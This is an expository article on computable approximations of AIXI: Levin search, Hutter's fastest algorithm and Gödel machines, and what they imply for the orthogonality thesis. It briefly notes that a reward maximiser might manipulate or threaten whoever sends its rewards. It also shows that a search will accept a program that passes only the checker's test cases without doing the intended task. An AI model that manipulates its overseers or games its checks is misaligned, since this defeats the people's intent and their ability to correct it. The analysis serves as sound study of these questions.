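# Computable approximations of AIXI and whether they can be given any goal

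## AIXI, its goal, and the question of limited computation

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that collects as much reward as possible, on average over all computable environments. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist now at Google DeepMind and the Australian National University, proposed it in 2000. The name joins "AI" to the Greek letter ξ (xi), Hutter's symbol for the agent's beliefs about the world. AIXI assumes almost nothing about its surroundings, but no computer can run it.

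People who write about the risks of advanced AI also cite AIXI because its formula has separate parts for prediction, planning and the goal. The part that specifies the goal is very small and looks replaceable. If it is, high intelligence could serve almost any goal. But an argument about agents that could exist has to apply to programs that a machine can run, and a program with limited time and memory may not keep its goal so separate from its prediction and planning.

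### The agent and its environment

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007) describes an agent and an environment that take turns. In cycle $k$ the agent outputs an action $a_k$, and the environment returns a percept consisting of an observation $o_k$, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward $r_k$. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history, and mathematically the agent is its policy. The agent's task is to maximize the sum of its rewards over a lifetime of $m$ cycles. In chess the reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times.

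The environment may respond to anything in the history, including an action from a thousand cycles ago, and nothing resets after a mistake. The problem is difficult because the agent doesn't know exactly how the environment works. If it did, it could still find the best policy by checking every possible behaviour, at least when the lifetime and the sets of actions and percepts are finite.

### The universal prior

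AIXI handles uncertainty with a method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. The method gives each string a weight, called its universal prior, which is the probability that a universal computer (one that can run any program) will produce output beginning with that string if fair coin flips supply its program. The flips produce a particular program of $\ell$ bits with probability $2^{-\ell}$, which is 1 in 1,024 for 10 bits and about one in a million for 20. The universal prior is therefore the sum of $2^{-\ell}$ over all the programs that would produce the string. A string of a million ones gets a far higher weight than a random string of the same length, because a short program can produce it, while the random string has no description much shorter than itself. Every computable hypothesis has a program that produces its predictions, so it gets a weight above zero.

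Learning then consists of eliminating the programs that contradict the data, while the rest keep their relative weights. Solomonoff proved that the resulting predictions converge to the true probabilities whenever the data come from a computable source. As Hutter presents the result, the expected squared gap between the predicted and true probability of the next bit, summed over the whole infinite run, is at most about $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2$ times the length of the shortest program for the source. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the sum is at most roughly 347 over infinitely many predictions, so the gaps must shrink towards zero. Hutter extended the method by letting the programs take the agent's actions as input. The predictions still converge for the actions that the agent actually takes.

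### The formula

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the agent in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[\,r_k+\cdots+r_m\,]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program that represents a possible environment, and $U$ is the universal computer that runs it on the agent's actions. AIXI predicts using the last sum, which adds up the weights of all programs that reproduce the percepts so far and then produce one particular future. The result is the weight of that future. The square bracket holds the total reward in that future. The alternating "max" and "sum" signs describe the planning. AIXI chooses the best action at each of its turns and averages over the possible percepts at each of the environment's turns, up to the last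 cycle. A chess program searches in much the same way, but it assumes the worst reply instead of averaging.

Suppose that one cycle remains and only two programs still fit the history, one of 10 bits and one of 12. The shorter program has four times the weight of the longer, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Pressing the left button gives a reward of 1 if the shorter program is correct and 0 otherwise. Pressing the right button gives a reward of 3 if the longer program is correct and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is 0.8 for left and 0.6 for right, so AIXI presses left.

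AIXI gives more weight to shorter programs, so it can choose the wrong action when a longer program is the true one. It is the best possible agent in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, *From AGI to ASI*, 2026). Another agent may well do better in a particular environment. The weights also depend somewhat on which universal computer defines the length of a program.

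### Reward and utility

The goal is in the square bracket, which only adds up rewards. Whatever sends the rewards determines what they are for, such as winning at chess or keeping a battery charged. Hutter expected that humans would eventually send them, because humans want to dictate what is good and what is wrong. AIXI has to learn what earns reward, along with everything else. One can give standard AIXI a new goal by changing the source of the rewards, without changing the agent.

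Strictly speaking, the agent's goal is to maximise its reward, whatever its designers had in mind. Hutter lists manipulating or threatening the teacher among the things a reward maximiser might do. An AIXI rewarded for every paperclip will make paperclips only as long as that is the best way to get the reward.

The alternative is a utility function, which scores every possible history by how good it is for the agent. Reward is the special case in which the score is the sum of the history's rewards. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) writes an agent as $\Pi(\xi, u, w, A, O)$, where $\xi$ is the prior, $u$ the utility function, $w$ a set of weights that make later times count for less, and $A$ and $O$ the available actions and observations. AIXI is the agent whose $u$ returns the reward. In this notation $u$ is a separate goal parameter, though one could argue that $w$ is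 also part of the goal, since it determines how much next year matters compared with today.

If the agent in the two-button example had the opposite goal, to get as little reward as possible, it would press right. The probabilities would still be 0.8 and 0.2, and the search would be the same. Over a longer run the two agents would learn different things, because each observes only the results of its own actions, but they would learn by the same rule.

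Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, rigorously replaced AIXI's reward sum with a general utility function, while keeping its prior and its maximisation. The choice of utility function is slightly less free than the notation suggests.

The utility function has to be continuous, meaning that a long enough beginning of the history fixes the utility of the whole to any desired accuracy. Without continuity, there may be no optimal policy, and so no ideal agent. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at time $t$ gives a utility of $1 - 1/t$. Pressing at some point is better than never pressing, but whenever the agent presses, it would have done better to wait one more step. Ordinary discounted rewards give a continuous utility function because the far future contributes almost nothing to their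 sum.

A second complication is that some programs in the mixture eventually stop producing percepts, and no algorithm can filter all of them out. Anyone who writes a new utility function therefore has to decide what utility to assign to a history that breaks off. They can treat the break as the agent's death and assign a utility to the shortened life, or treat it as ignorance about what comes next and, for example, assume the worst continuation. The two interpretations give the same answer when rewards are never negative and can be zero, which is why standard AIXI did not require a choice between them.

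They can differ when rewards are negative. Wyeth and Hutter found that with non-negative rewards that include zero, the value of a policy is lower semicomputable, meaning a program can approach it from below without ever knowing how close it is. If the sign of every reward is reversed, this property is typically lost under the death reading, and a program can approach the value only from above. So the formula accepts both a goal and its exact opposite, but a computer can't estimate their values in the same way.

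### The orthogonality thesis and the argument from AIXI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) holds that intelligence and final goals are independent, so an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent it is. A very intelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or about calculating the digits of pi. The thesis concerns what is possible, and Bostrom adds in a note that it doesn't make it easy to give a machine the goal one wants.

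*Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference article that Eliezer Yudkowsky edits with others, separates the claim that agents with any goal can exist from the stronger claim that the goal adds no difficulty beyond that of computing it. The stronger claim is about how much computation an agent needs, and we can't learn much about that from an agent with unlimited computation.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong (2013) uses AIXI to argue for the thesis, but first narrows it. Taken literally, the thesis is false because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. An agent that wants to be much less efficient, for example, won't stay intelligent for long. Other goals are too unwieldy for any agent to use, such as one that takes twenty years to check. Armstrong therefore defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any goal "of feasible complexity"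 that doesn't refer to the agent's intelligence.

The argument itself is short:

1. Any goal that one can measure can be paired with a reward signal that pays the agent for achieving it.
2. AIXI is the best possible maximiser of reward signals.
3. AIXI is incomputable, but computable variants approximate its efficiency. Armstrong names AIXItl, Hutter's agent that chooses among programs of limited length and running time, and the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the change is worth making.
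4. All these methods work for any reward signal.

An earlier draft that Armstrong posted online, *General purpose intelligence*, made the stronger claim that the methods would work for "whatever utility function is plugged into them". The published wording is safer, since Hutter built AIXItl to maximise reward, but it also proves less. It gives us an agent that pursues a reward signal, and if the agent can get the signal some other way, it doesn't quite have the goal the signal was meant to represent. Armstrong sets aside the problems of measuring a goal. The utility version avoids some of these problems, but its $u$ still depends only on actions and percepts, so a utility function for paperclips has to recognise paperclips in a stream of camera images.

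The argument depends mostly on the third step. Armstrong asks for an algorithm that one could in theory implement, but AIXI isn't one, so it alone establishes nothing about agents of that kind. The argument therefore requires that the computable variants, like AIXI, allow one goal to be replaced with another while everything else stays the same. Armstrong grants that these variants need enormous resources, and then gives other arguments for agents that could exist in our world.

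### Computable, and computable in the limit

Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI is not computable, whichever universal computer is used to define it. Suppose it were computable. Then someone could write an environment that runs a copy of AIXI, gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what the copy does, and gives a reward of 1 in every cycle after the agent first deviates. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own actions, so it would come to expect almost no reward from continuing to match the copy. But this environment is one of the programs in AIXI's mixture, so the expected value of deviating is always at least that program's weight. AIXI would eventually have to deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction. Similarly, for any computable agent, there is a computable environment that gives it no reward but would have rewarded it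 for acting differently.

A program can approximate some incomputable quantities by repeatedly improving its guess. For example, to guess whether a given program ever halts, one can start with "no", run the program, and change the guess to "yes" if it halts. The final guess is always correct, but while the guess is still "no", nobody can tell whether it is final. A quantity is "computable in the limit" if such guesses become correct, or as close as one likes, after enough running time, even if there is no way to tell how much is enough. Leike and Hutter regard this as the minimum requirement for an ideal agent, because an ordinary computer can't even approximate anything that doesn't meet it.

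Hutter had described AIXI's actions as computable in the limit. Leike and Hutter found that by default they are not, and attribute this to two causes.

One difficulty is ties. If two actions have exactly the same value, a program's estimates of the two may keep overtaking each other forever, and its choice may never settle. Either action would do, but it is hard to detect that they are tied. An agent can avoid the problem by accepting any action whose value is within a small margin ε of the best, and the margin can even shrink towards zero over time.

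The other source is the original definition of value over an infinite future, which counts only the rewards in histories that never break off. Take an environment with two actions, where the first pays 1 and ends everything, and the second pays a tiny amount and lets the world continue for ever with no further reward. An agent that follows the original definition takes the tiny amount. Leike and Hutter replace this definition with a recursive one, which counts each reward as it arrives. Their results then look like this:

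| Version of AIXI | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite future, original definition | Not computable in the limit, for some universal computers | Not computable in the limit, for some universal computers and some ε |
| Infinite future, recursive definition | Not computable; computability in the limit not settled | Computable in the limit |
| Fixed lifetime, either definition | Not computable; computability in the limit not settled | Computable in the limit |

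This partly supports the argument from AIXI, because there is a program whose choices eventually settle on ones nearly as good as AIXI's. But an agent with a deadline has to act on the program's current guess, without knowing how good it is. Planning also requires a lot of computation. With two possible actions and two possible percepts per cycle, a plan for 50 cycles has about $10^{30}$ possible futures to consider. A program that finishes in time has to leave out hypotheses, futures, or both, and which ones it can safely leave out may depend on its goal. For example, an agent whose only goal is to count grains of sand doesn't need a good model of the stock market.

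So for each algorithm that is supposed to stand in for AIXI, there are three things to find out:

- **Where is the goal entered?** In AIXI it is either the reward that the environment sends or the function $u$. A working program might take its goal from a line of code, or from the data that someone trained it on, and in the second case there may be no single place to point to.
- **Which goals does the resource bound exclude?** AIXI in its utility form needs only a continuous function, and it can evaluate that function for free. A bounded agent has to pay for evaluating its goal out of the same budget that it uses for predicting and planning. Armstrong's "feasible complexity" leaves open where the line falls.
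- **What does it cost to replace the goal?** With AIXI one writes a different $u$ and the same equation defines the new agent. A program that has learned how the world responds to its actions might be able to reuse that knowledge. One that has learned only how much reward each action brings may have to start again.

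## Levin search: running every program and checking the answers

In 1973, 27 years before Hutter proposed AIXI, the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin published a way to solve problems by running all possible programs at once. Levin search gives a program of $\ell$ bits a $2^{-\ell}$ share of the computing time, the same number the universal prior uses as a degree of belief. It works only on problems whose answers are easy to check, and on those it is, in a weak sense, as fast as any method can be. Unlike AIXI, it doesn't learn about an environment or act in one.

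### Problems with checkable answers

Levin search works on inversion problems, which means finding a $y$ with $g(y) = x$, given a target $x$ and a function $g$ that a computer can evaluate quickly. If $g$ multiplies two whole numbers, inverting it means factoring, such as finding 89 and 97 from 8,633. If $g$ checks each step of a proof and returns the statement at the end, inverting it means finding a proof of a given theorem.

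Trying every $y$ often solves such a problem, but it may take impractically long. In *Universal Sequential Search Problems*, Levin objects to algorithms that need a "fantastically large amount of work". He states a theorem that every problem of this type has an algorithm as fast as any other, up to a constant factor and an extra term about as large as the length of $x$. The paper contains "not a single proof", as *Levin's Great Discoveries* (2011) points out, so the details of the algorithm come from later accounts.

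Levin recalls in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* that Andrei Kolmogorov, the leading figure in the field in Moscow, found this kind of optimality too abstract. Kolmogorov preferred Levin's other result, that all search problems reduce to a few universal ones. Levin hurried to publish both in one paper after trouble with the authorities put access to journals at risk.

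### How the search divides its time

*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes Levin search, which runs all programs in parallel and gives each program $p$, of length $\ell(p)$, a fraction $2^{-\ell(p)}$ of the time. Because a program can output anything, the search applies $g$ to each output and stops if the result is $x$. The time for checking a program's output comes out of that program's share.

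The shares have to add up to no more than one computer. There are $2^{\ell}$ strings of $\ell$ bits, so if every string counted as a program, the shares for each length would already add up to 1, and the total over all lengths would be infinite. The solution is to write programs in a prefix-free code, in which no program is the beginning of another. Imagine flipping a coin forever. The flips begin with the program $p$ with probability $2^{-\ell(p)}$, and they can't begin with two different programs, because the shorter would then be the beginning of the longer. The probabilities of events that exclude one another add up to at most 1, so

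$$\sum_p 2^{-\ell(p)} \le 1.$$

This is the Kraft inequality. For example, if the only programs were 0, 10, 110 and 111, they would get 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 of the machine's time, which adds up to all of it.

Now suppose that some program $p$ solves the problem, and let $t_p(x)$ be the time it takes to run plus the time $g$ takes to check its answer. After the search has run for a time $T$, $p$ has received $2^{-\ell(p)}\,T$ of it. The search therefore ends, at the latest, when this amount reaches $t_p(x)$, which gives the bound

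$$T \le 2^{\ell(p)}\, t_p(x).$$

The search may end earlier if another program finds an answer first. Nobody has to know $p$ or prove that it works, because $g$ checks the answer. The bound holds for every program that solves the problem, so the smallest such bound applies. Since the length of $p$ doesn't depend on $x$, the factor $2^{\ell(p)}$ stays constant as the problems get larger.

Hutter compares two schedules that Ming Li and Paul Vitányi gave in a textbook. SIMPLE numbers the programs and runs the first in every second step, the second in every second step that remains, and so on, in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. SEARCH works in phases, and in phase $i$ it runs every program $p$ shorter than $i$ bits for $2^{i-\ell(p)}$ steps, where $\ell(p)$ is the program's length in bits. A 10-bit program therefore gets 4 steps in phase 12 and 1,024 steps in phase 20. Restarting every program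 in each phase avoids storing a vast number of half-finished ones. Each phase takes up to about twice as long as the one before, so the restarts and the rounding slow the search by at most a factor of about four.

SIMPLE gives program number 1,000 only one step in $2^{1000}$, while SEARCH gives it about one in a million if its code is 20 bits long. Yet the two schedules are equally good by the standard of Levin's theorem, which ignores constant factors, however large. Hutter noticed that this is because SEARCH is itself a program and so has a number on SIMPLE's list. If that number were 1,000, SIMPLE would be slower than SEARCH by a factor of roughly $2^{1000}$ at most. The same bound holds for programs further down the list, where Li and Vitányi had suggested that SIMPLE scales worse.

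### What the constant costs

Suppose that a program exists that solves a problem in one microsecond, checking included. The time Levin search may need to find the answer depends on the length of that program:

| Length of the program | Search time, at most |
|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1 second |
| 30 bits | 18 minutes |
| 40 bits | 13 days |
| 50 bits | 36 years |
| 100 bits | 4 × 10¹⁶ years |

A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of ordinary text, and the last figure is about three million times the age of the universe. Faster hardware hardly helps, since a thousandfold speedup makes up for only ten more bits of program length. Hutter later removed the multiplicative factor by searching through proofs as well as programs, but his method adds an enormous constant to the running time.

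Levin's own description of the search combines length and time in one number. The complexity $Kt$ of an answer is the smallest sum, over all programs that produce it, of the program's length and the base-2 logarithm of the time needed to run it and check the result. The search tries possible answers in order of $Kt$, and takes a time of about $2^k$ to try all those with $Kt$ up to $k$. If one program is ten bits shorter than another, it can therefore take about a thousand times longer to run and the search can still reach its answer equally early.

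Levin doubts that the constants have to be enormous. Each extra bit of program length doubles the search time, so the search needs a very concise programming language, and Levin suspects that people have one built in. Human brains evolved for jumping in trees, yet people can prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and they largely agree about which ideas are neat and which are cumbersome. Levin calls this "just a feeling" and leaves open whether a universal search problem, such as colouring graphs with three colours, has an algorithm that no other algorithm can beat tenfold on any infinite subset of the inputs.

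I don't think—

a sceptic might reply—that the comparison is fair, because mathematicians start with years of schooling and centuries of earlier results. Levin search starts with neither, although a network trained on data can learn which programs to try first and so shorten the search.

### 3-SAT and a fast algorithm nobody had found

The theorem gives little information about actual speed, as the problem 3-SAT shows. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether $n$ on/off switches can be set to obey every rule on a list. Each rule names up to three switches and a position for each, and a setting obeys the rule if it puts at least one of them in its named position. For example, a rule might require switch 4 to be on or switch 7 to be off. Trying every setting takes about $2^n$ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that every algorithm for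 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed $c$ above zero.

OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of Anthropic's algorithm on October 16 with no human input. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm for $n$ switches and $m$ rules as

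$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\; 2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of $n$, which makes the algorithm subexponential.

To write 3-SAT as an inversion problem, let $y$ be a list of rules together with a setting, and let $g$ return the list if the setting obeys every rule on it. The new algorithms count the settings that work, and a short loop can use those counts to find one. The loop turns switch 1 on and counts the settings that still work. If there are none, it turns switch 1 off. It then does the same for each remaining switch. The loop and the counting algorithm make a program of fixed length, and Levin search runs every program, including those that nobody has written yet. By Levin's theorem, the search had therefore been subexponential on satisfiable formulas (lists of rules that some setting obeys) since 1973. For the last 27 of those years,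 many computer scientists worked on the assumption that no such algorithm existed.

The search runs forever on an unsatisfiable formula because there is no solution to find. Running an exhaustive search alongside it eventually gives an answer, but that takes about $2^n$ steps.

None of this would have helped anyone solve a formula. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimates that Anthropic's algorithm overtakes the best earlier ones only beyond about $2^{2.2 \times 10^{12}}$ variables, and lowers this threshold to $2^{8.6 \times 10^{9}}$. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's better algorithm tries every setting on all inputs with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, traced the constants through OpenAI's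 proof and found that, for formulas with at most a few clauses per variable, it guarantees no gain over trying every setting until the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits.

So on any formula that fits in a computer, Levin search would finish sooner by running a short program that tries every setting than by running one of the new algorithms. If that short program is 100 bits long, the search may take $2^{100}$ times as long as running it directly. On formulas large enough for the new algorithms to be faster, the factor $2^{\ell(p)}$ hardly matters, because even a million-bit program adds only a million to an exponent that is already astronomically large.

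The improvement is also small in theoretical terms. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) point out in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that it leaves plausible a 1990 hypothesis that rules out running times such as $2^{n^{0.99}}$. Fortnow adds that the improvement gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. For practical 3-SAT solving, Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, an established method that learns a new rule from each dead end.

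### The Towers of Hanoi

People have used Levin search successfully on small problems. Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (2004) extends it to a series of tasks. It stores the programs that solved earlier tasks, and new programs can call them, copy them or use them to change which instructions the search tries first. The search spends about half its time extending the most recent successful program and the other half on programs that start from scratch, so old solutions can't slow it down by much.

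Schmidhuber tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, which is over a billion for 30 disks. The solver found a short recursive program that works for any number of disks, and ran it on every case up to 30. The experiment took about four days on a personal computer. In that time the solver tested about 94 billion beginnings of programs, using about 680 billion (roughly $2^{39}$) steps.

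The solver had a good deal of help. Schmidhuber supplied a language of several dozen instructions, including ones for defining recursive procedures, moving a disk and swapping the roles of the pegs. The solver also worked on an easier task first, writing $n$ ones followed by $n$ twos. It found a recursive program for this too, and the Hanoi program begins by making the instructions from that solution more likely. Schmidhuber estimated that this made the search about a thousand times faster. Without the easier task, a search of two or three days might have taken six to eight years.

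### The checker as the goal

In Levin search, the goal parameter is the checker $g$, together with the target $x$. The search calls $g$ on each output, and the rest of the algorithm stays the same whatever $g$ tests for, so it can look for the factors of a number, a proof of a theorem or a way to break into a piece of software.

The search accepts any program that passes $g$, even if that program doesn't do what the person who wrote $g$ wanted. Suppose someone wants a sorting program and writes a $g$ that tries each candidate on ten lists. A program that handles only those ten lists passes, and the search will return it if it finds it before one that sorts any list.

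The resource bound rules out slow checkers first. If each check takes a day, finding a 30-bit program may take up to $2^{30}$ days, or about three million years. With Armstrong's example of a goal that takes twenty years to check, it could take over 20 billion years. This limit is stricter than AIXI's, because AIXI's definition doesn't count the time needed to evaluate its utility function.

Some goals have no suitable checker. One can quickly verify that a setting obeys every rule, but when no setting does, no known kind of proof of that is always short and quick to check. Yes-or-no questions cause trouble more generally. *On Optimal Inverters* includes a proof of Larry Stockmeyer's result that some problem solvable in exponential time has no optimal algorithm for recognising its "yes" cases. People have adapted Levin search to optimization with a time limit, but Hutter notes that reinforcement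 learning, the problem AIXI addresses, doesn't fit the inversion form. An agent in an unknown environment can't check an action before taking it. It learns what the action was worth only afterwards, when it may be too late to try another.

Replacing one goal with another takes a single edit, but plain Levin search then has to start from scratch. The new search can also be much slower. If the shortest good program for the new goal is ten bits longer and equally fast, the bound on search time is about a thousand times higher. The program's length depends on the language, and Schmidhuber had fitted the language to the puzzle in the Hanoi experiment. Someone adapting the same solver to chess could easily replace the checker, but the instruction for moving a disk would be useless, and they would probably have to write new instructions before the search could finish in four days.

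## Hutter's fastest algorithm and the Gödel machine

Levin search works only if it can check each answer, and a program of $\ell$ bits can slow it down by a factor of $2^\ell$. In 2002 Hutter published an algorithm that avoids both problems by searching for proofs that a program is correct. Schmidhuber then proposed the Gödel machine, which searches for proofs that it should rewrite its own code. A blind search for either kind of proof is far too slow to be practical. In 2025 researchers got a self-rewriting program to work by replacing the proofs with tests, which also changed the goals it could be given.

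### Searching for proofs as well as programs

Hutter's algorithm starts from an input $x$ and a specification $p^*$, which is either a program or a formal definition of a function. It has to compute $p^*(x)$ quickly, even if the only program anyone knows for the job is slow. It runs three processes at once:

- Process A gets 10% of the computer's time and goes through all possible proofs in a formal system of logic, in order of length. When a proof establishes that a program $p$ computes the same function as $p^*$ and never takes longer than a time bound $t_p(x)$, A puts $p$ and $t_p$ on a list.
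- Process B gets another 10% and computes the time bounds for the input at hand. It divides its time much as Levin search does, giving each entry a share of $2^{-\ell(p)-\ell(t_p)}$, and keeps track of the program with the lowest bound.
- Process C gets the remaining 80% and runs that program for 1 step, then from the start for 2 steps, then for 4 and so on, changing programs when B finds a better one. When a program finishes, C prints the result and stops everything.

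The algorithm doesn't have to check the answer, because A has already proved that the program is correct. If $p$ is any program that provably computes the right function within a provable time bound, the total time is at most

$$5\,t_p(x) + d_p\cdot \mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p,$$

where $\mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x)$ is the time it takes to compute the bound itself. Nobody has to know $p$ or its proof in advance. The factor of 5 comes from process C. Because C doubles the length of its runs, the first run that is long enough is at most twice as long as necessary, and all the runs together are at most four times as long. C has only 80% of the computer, which turns the 4 into a 5.

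The two constants don't depend on $x$, but they are enormous:

$$d_p = 40\cdot 2^{\ell(p)+\ell(t_p)}, \qquad c_p = 40\cdot 2^{\ell(\mathrm{proof})+1}\cdot O\big(\ell(\mathrm{proof})^2\big).$$

A may have to try almost $2^{\ell+1}$ strings of at most $\ell$ bits as proofs, and the time to check each one grows with the square of its length. For a proof of 1,000 bits, which is about as long as 125 characters of text, $c_p$ comes to about $10^{309}$ steps if the unknown factor in the checking time is 1. A supercomputer that does $10^{18}$ steps a second would need roughly $10^{273}$ times the age of the universe. The other constant, $d_p$, is smaller, at about $5 \times 10^{31}$ if the program and its time bound total 100 bits.

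Hutter illustrates the theorem with the multiplication of two $n \times n$ matrices. The standard method takes about $2n^3$ steps, and in 1969 Volker Strassen published one that takes a constant multiple of $n^{2.81}$. Levin search is a poor fit for this problem because it has to check each product, and Hutter knew of no check that takes fewer than about $n^{2.81}$ steps. If there is a method that provably takes only $d\,n^2\log n$ steps for some constant $d$, then Hutter's algorithm already needs at most $5d\,n^2\log n$ steps plus a constant and some negligible terms, even though nobody has found such a method. But if the shortest proof had 1,000 bits, Hutter's algorithm would overtake the standard method only for matrices with about $10^{103}$ rows, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about $10^{80}$).

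The algorithm ignores every program that has no proof. This restriction is necessary because, as Manuel Blum showed in 1967, some problems have no fastest program, so any program that solves them can be replaced by a much faster one. When nobody has a good time bound for a program, as with many methods for the travelling salesman problem, the guarantee weakens from a factor of 5 to $5 + d_p$.

### The specification as the goal

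The goal parameter is $p^*$, and everything else is a fixed program. Hutter concludes that wrapping the algorithm around the shortest program that provably computes a function adds only a fixed number of bits. The result is as fast as any program that provably computes the function, up to the factor of 5 and the two constants. Making a program fast therefore takes no more extra bits for a complicated goal than for a simple one. The waiting time does differ, since a proof that is ten bits longer makes $c_p$ about a thousand times larger.

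The goal has to be precise. Hutter writes, "For poorly specified problems, Theorem 1 does not help at all." For example, nobody has a formal definition of what a paperclip looks like in a camera image. If a trained image classifier were used as the specification, the algorithm would only look for faster programs that give the same output as the classifier on every image, including the images the classifier gets wrong.

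Process A never uses $x$, so it can continue where it stopped when a new input arrives, and the algorithm spends the time $c_p$ only once per goal. Replacing the goal takes a single edit, but it makes the list useless because every program on it provably computes the old function, so A has to start again.

Hutter's algorithm itself is one program that A can never put on the list. A proof that it always gives the right answer would also prove that the formal system is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. This matters little for Hutter's algorithm, but it causes serious trouble for a machine that has to reason about its own future.

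### A machine that rewrites itself

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, pointed out that Hutter's algorithm can never reduce its own constants, because its proof search is fixed. A Gödel machine can rewrite any of its software, including the part that searches for proofs.

It starts with a solver, which can be any program that does something useful, such as an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. A proof searcher runs alongside it. Instead of going through proofs one by one, the searcher applies a version of Levin search to programs that write proofs, since a short program can sometimes write a very long proof. The proofs start from axioms that describe:

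- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the contents of memory
- the initial contents of memory, including the software itself
- whatever the programmers know about the environment
- the rewards and costs, for example that a certain input adds 3 to the total reward
- the utility function.

The axioms also include the ordinary rules of arithmetic and probability. The software can contain a full description of itself without circularity, because a program can print its own code.

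A typical utility function is the expected sum of rewards from now until the end of the machine's life at time $T$:

$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\Big[\sum_{\tau = \mathrm{now}}^{T} r(\tau)\ \Big|\ s, Env\Big],$$

where $s$ is the state of the machine, $Env$ the state of the environment, $r$ the reward, and $\mu$ the probabilities that govern the environment, which may be unknown. The proof searcher looks for a new program together with a proof of what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

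$$u(\text{switch to the new program at } t_1) > u(\text{keep the current software at } t_1).$$

The time $t_1$ is slightly in the future because checking the proof and switching take time. As soon as the machine has such a proof, it hands control to the new program, which may overwrite everything else.

The machine only has to prove which utility is higher; it doesn't have to calculate either one. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine controls an agent that has to avoid hunger. It is 8 p.m., the fridge is empty and the shops close at 8.30. There is no time to find the best route to the supermarket, but the machine can probably prove that it should change its plan and leave now. It can work out the route on the way.

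### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite is "globally optimal", but in a narrower sense than it sounds. It means that, if the axioms are consistent, switching to the new software now has a higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to find an alternative. This follows almost directly from the target theorem, because the value of keeping the current software already includes every better rewrite the machine might find later. The machine therefore won't make a small improvement that would prevent a much larger one later.

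This doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a proof. Schmidhuber notes that for some environments and utility functions no target theorem is provable, so the machine never changes its initial software. It also ignores any improvement that it can't prove useful within its time and memory. Consistent axioms can also be false. If one of them gives the wrong speed for a memory chip, the machine can validly deduce that it should make a harmful change.

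*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a more basic problem. Suppose a Gödel machine considers switching to a new version that also acts only on proofs from the same axioms. To show that the new version will act well, the machine must prove that whatever the new version proves is true. This would also prove that the axioms never lead to a contradiction. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the machine can't prove that from the axioms if they are consistent. So it can't justify even an obviously safe rewrite in this way. This is called the Löbian obstacle, after a related theorem by the logician Martin Löb.

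Adding an axiom that the machine's own proofs are always true makes the system inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares show with an example that the underlying reasoning is bad even outside formal logic. An agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a good argument that the button will get pressed later. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it waits. It reasons the same way at every later step and never presses the button.

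Partial solutions exist for agents somewhat simpler than a Gödel machine. In one, the agent starts with a strong set of axioms and moves to a slightly weaker set with each rewrite, because the stronger set can prove that the weaker one is trustworthy. An agent that starts with seven extra levels of axioms can therefore rewrite itself seven times. Another construction allows unlimited rewrites, but each version can trust the next only on statements of a restricted form, such as a claim that, for any given time, nothing bad happens up to that time.

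According to Fallenstein and Soares, the Gödel machine also has difficulty proving that switching to new software is strictly better than keeping its current software, which it must do before it switches. It can't rule out that its axioms are inconsistent, in which case its current software could "prove" anything and might happen to switch to the best possible program.

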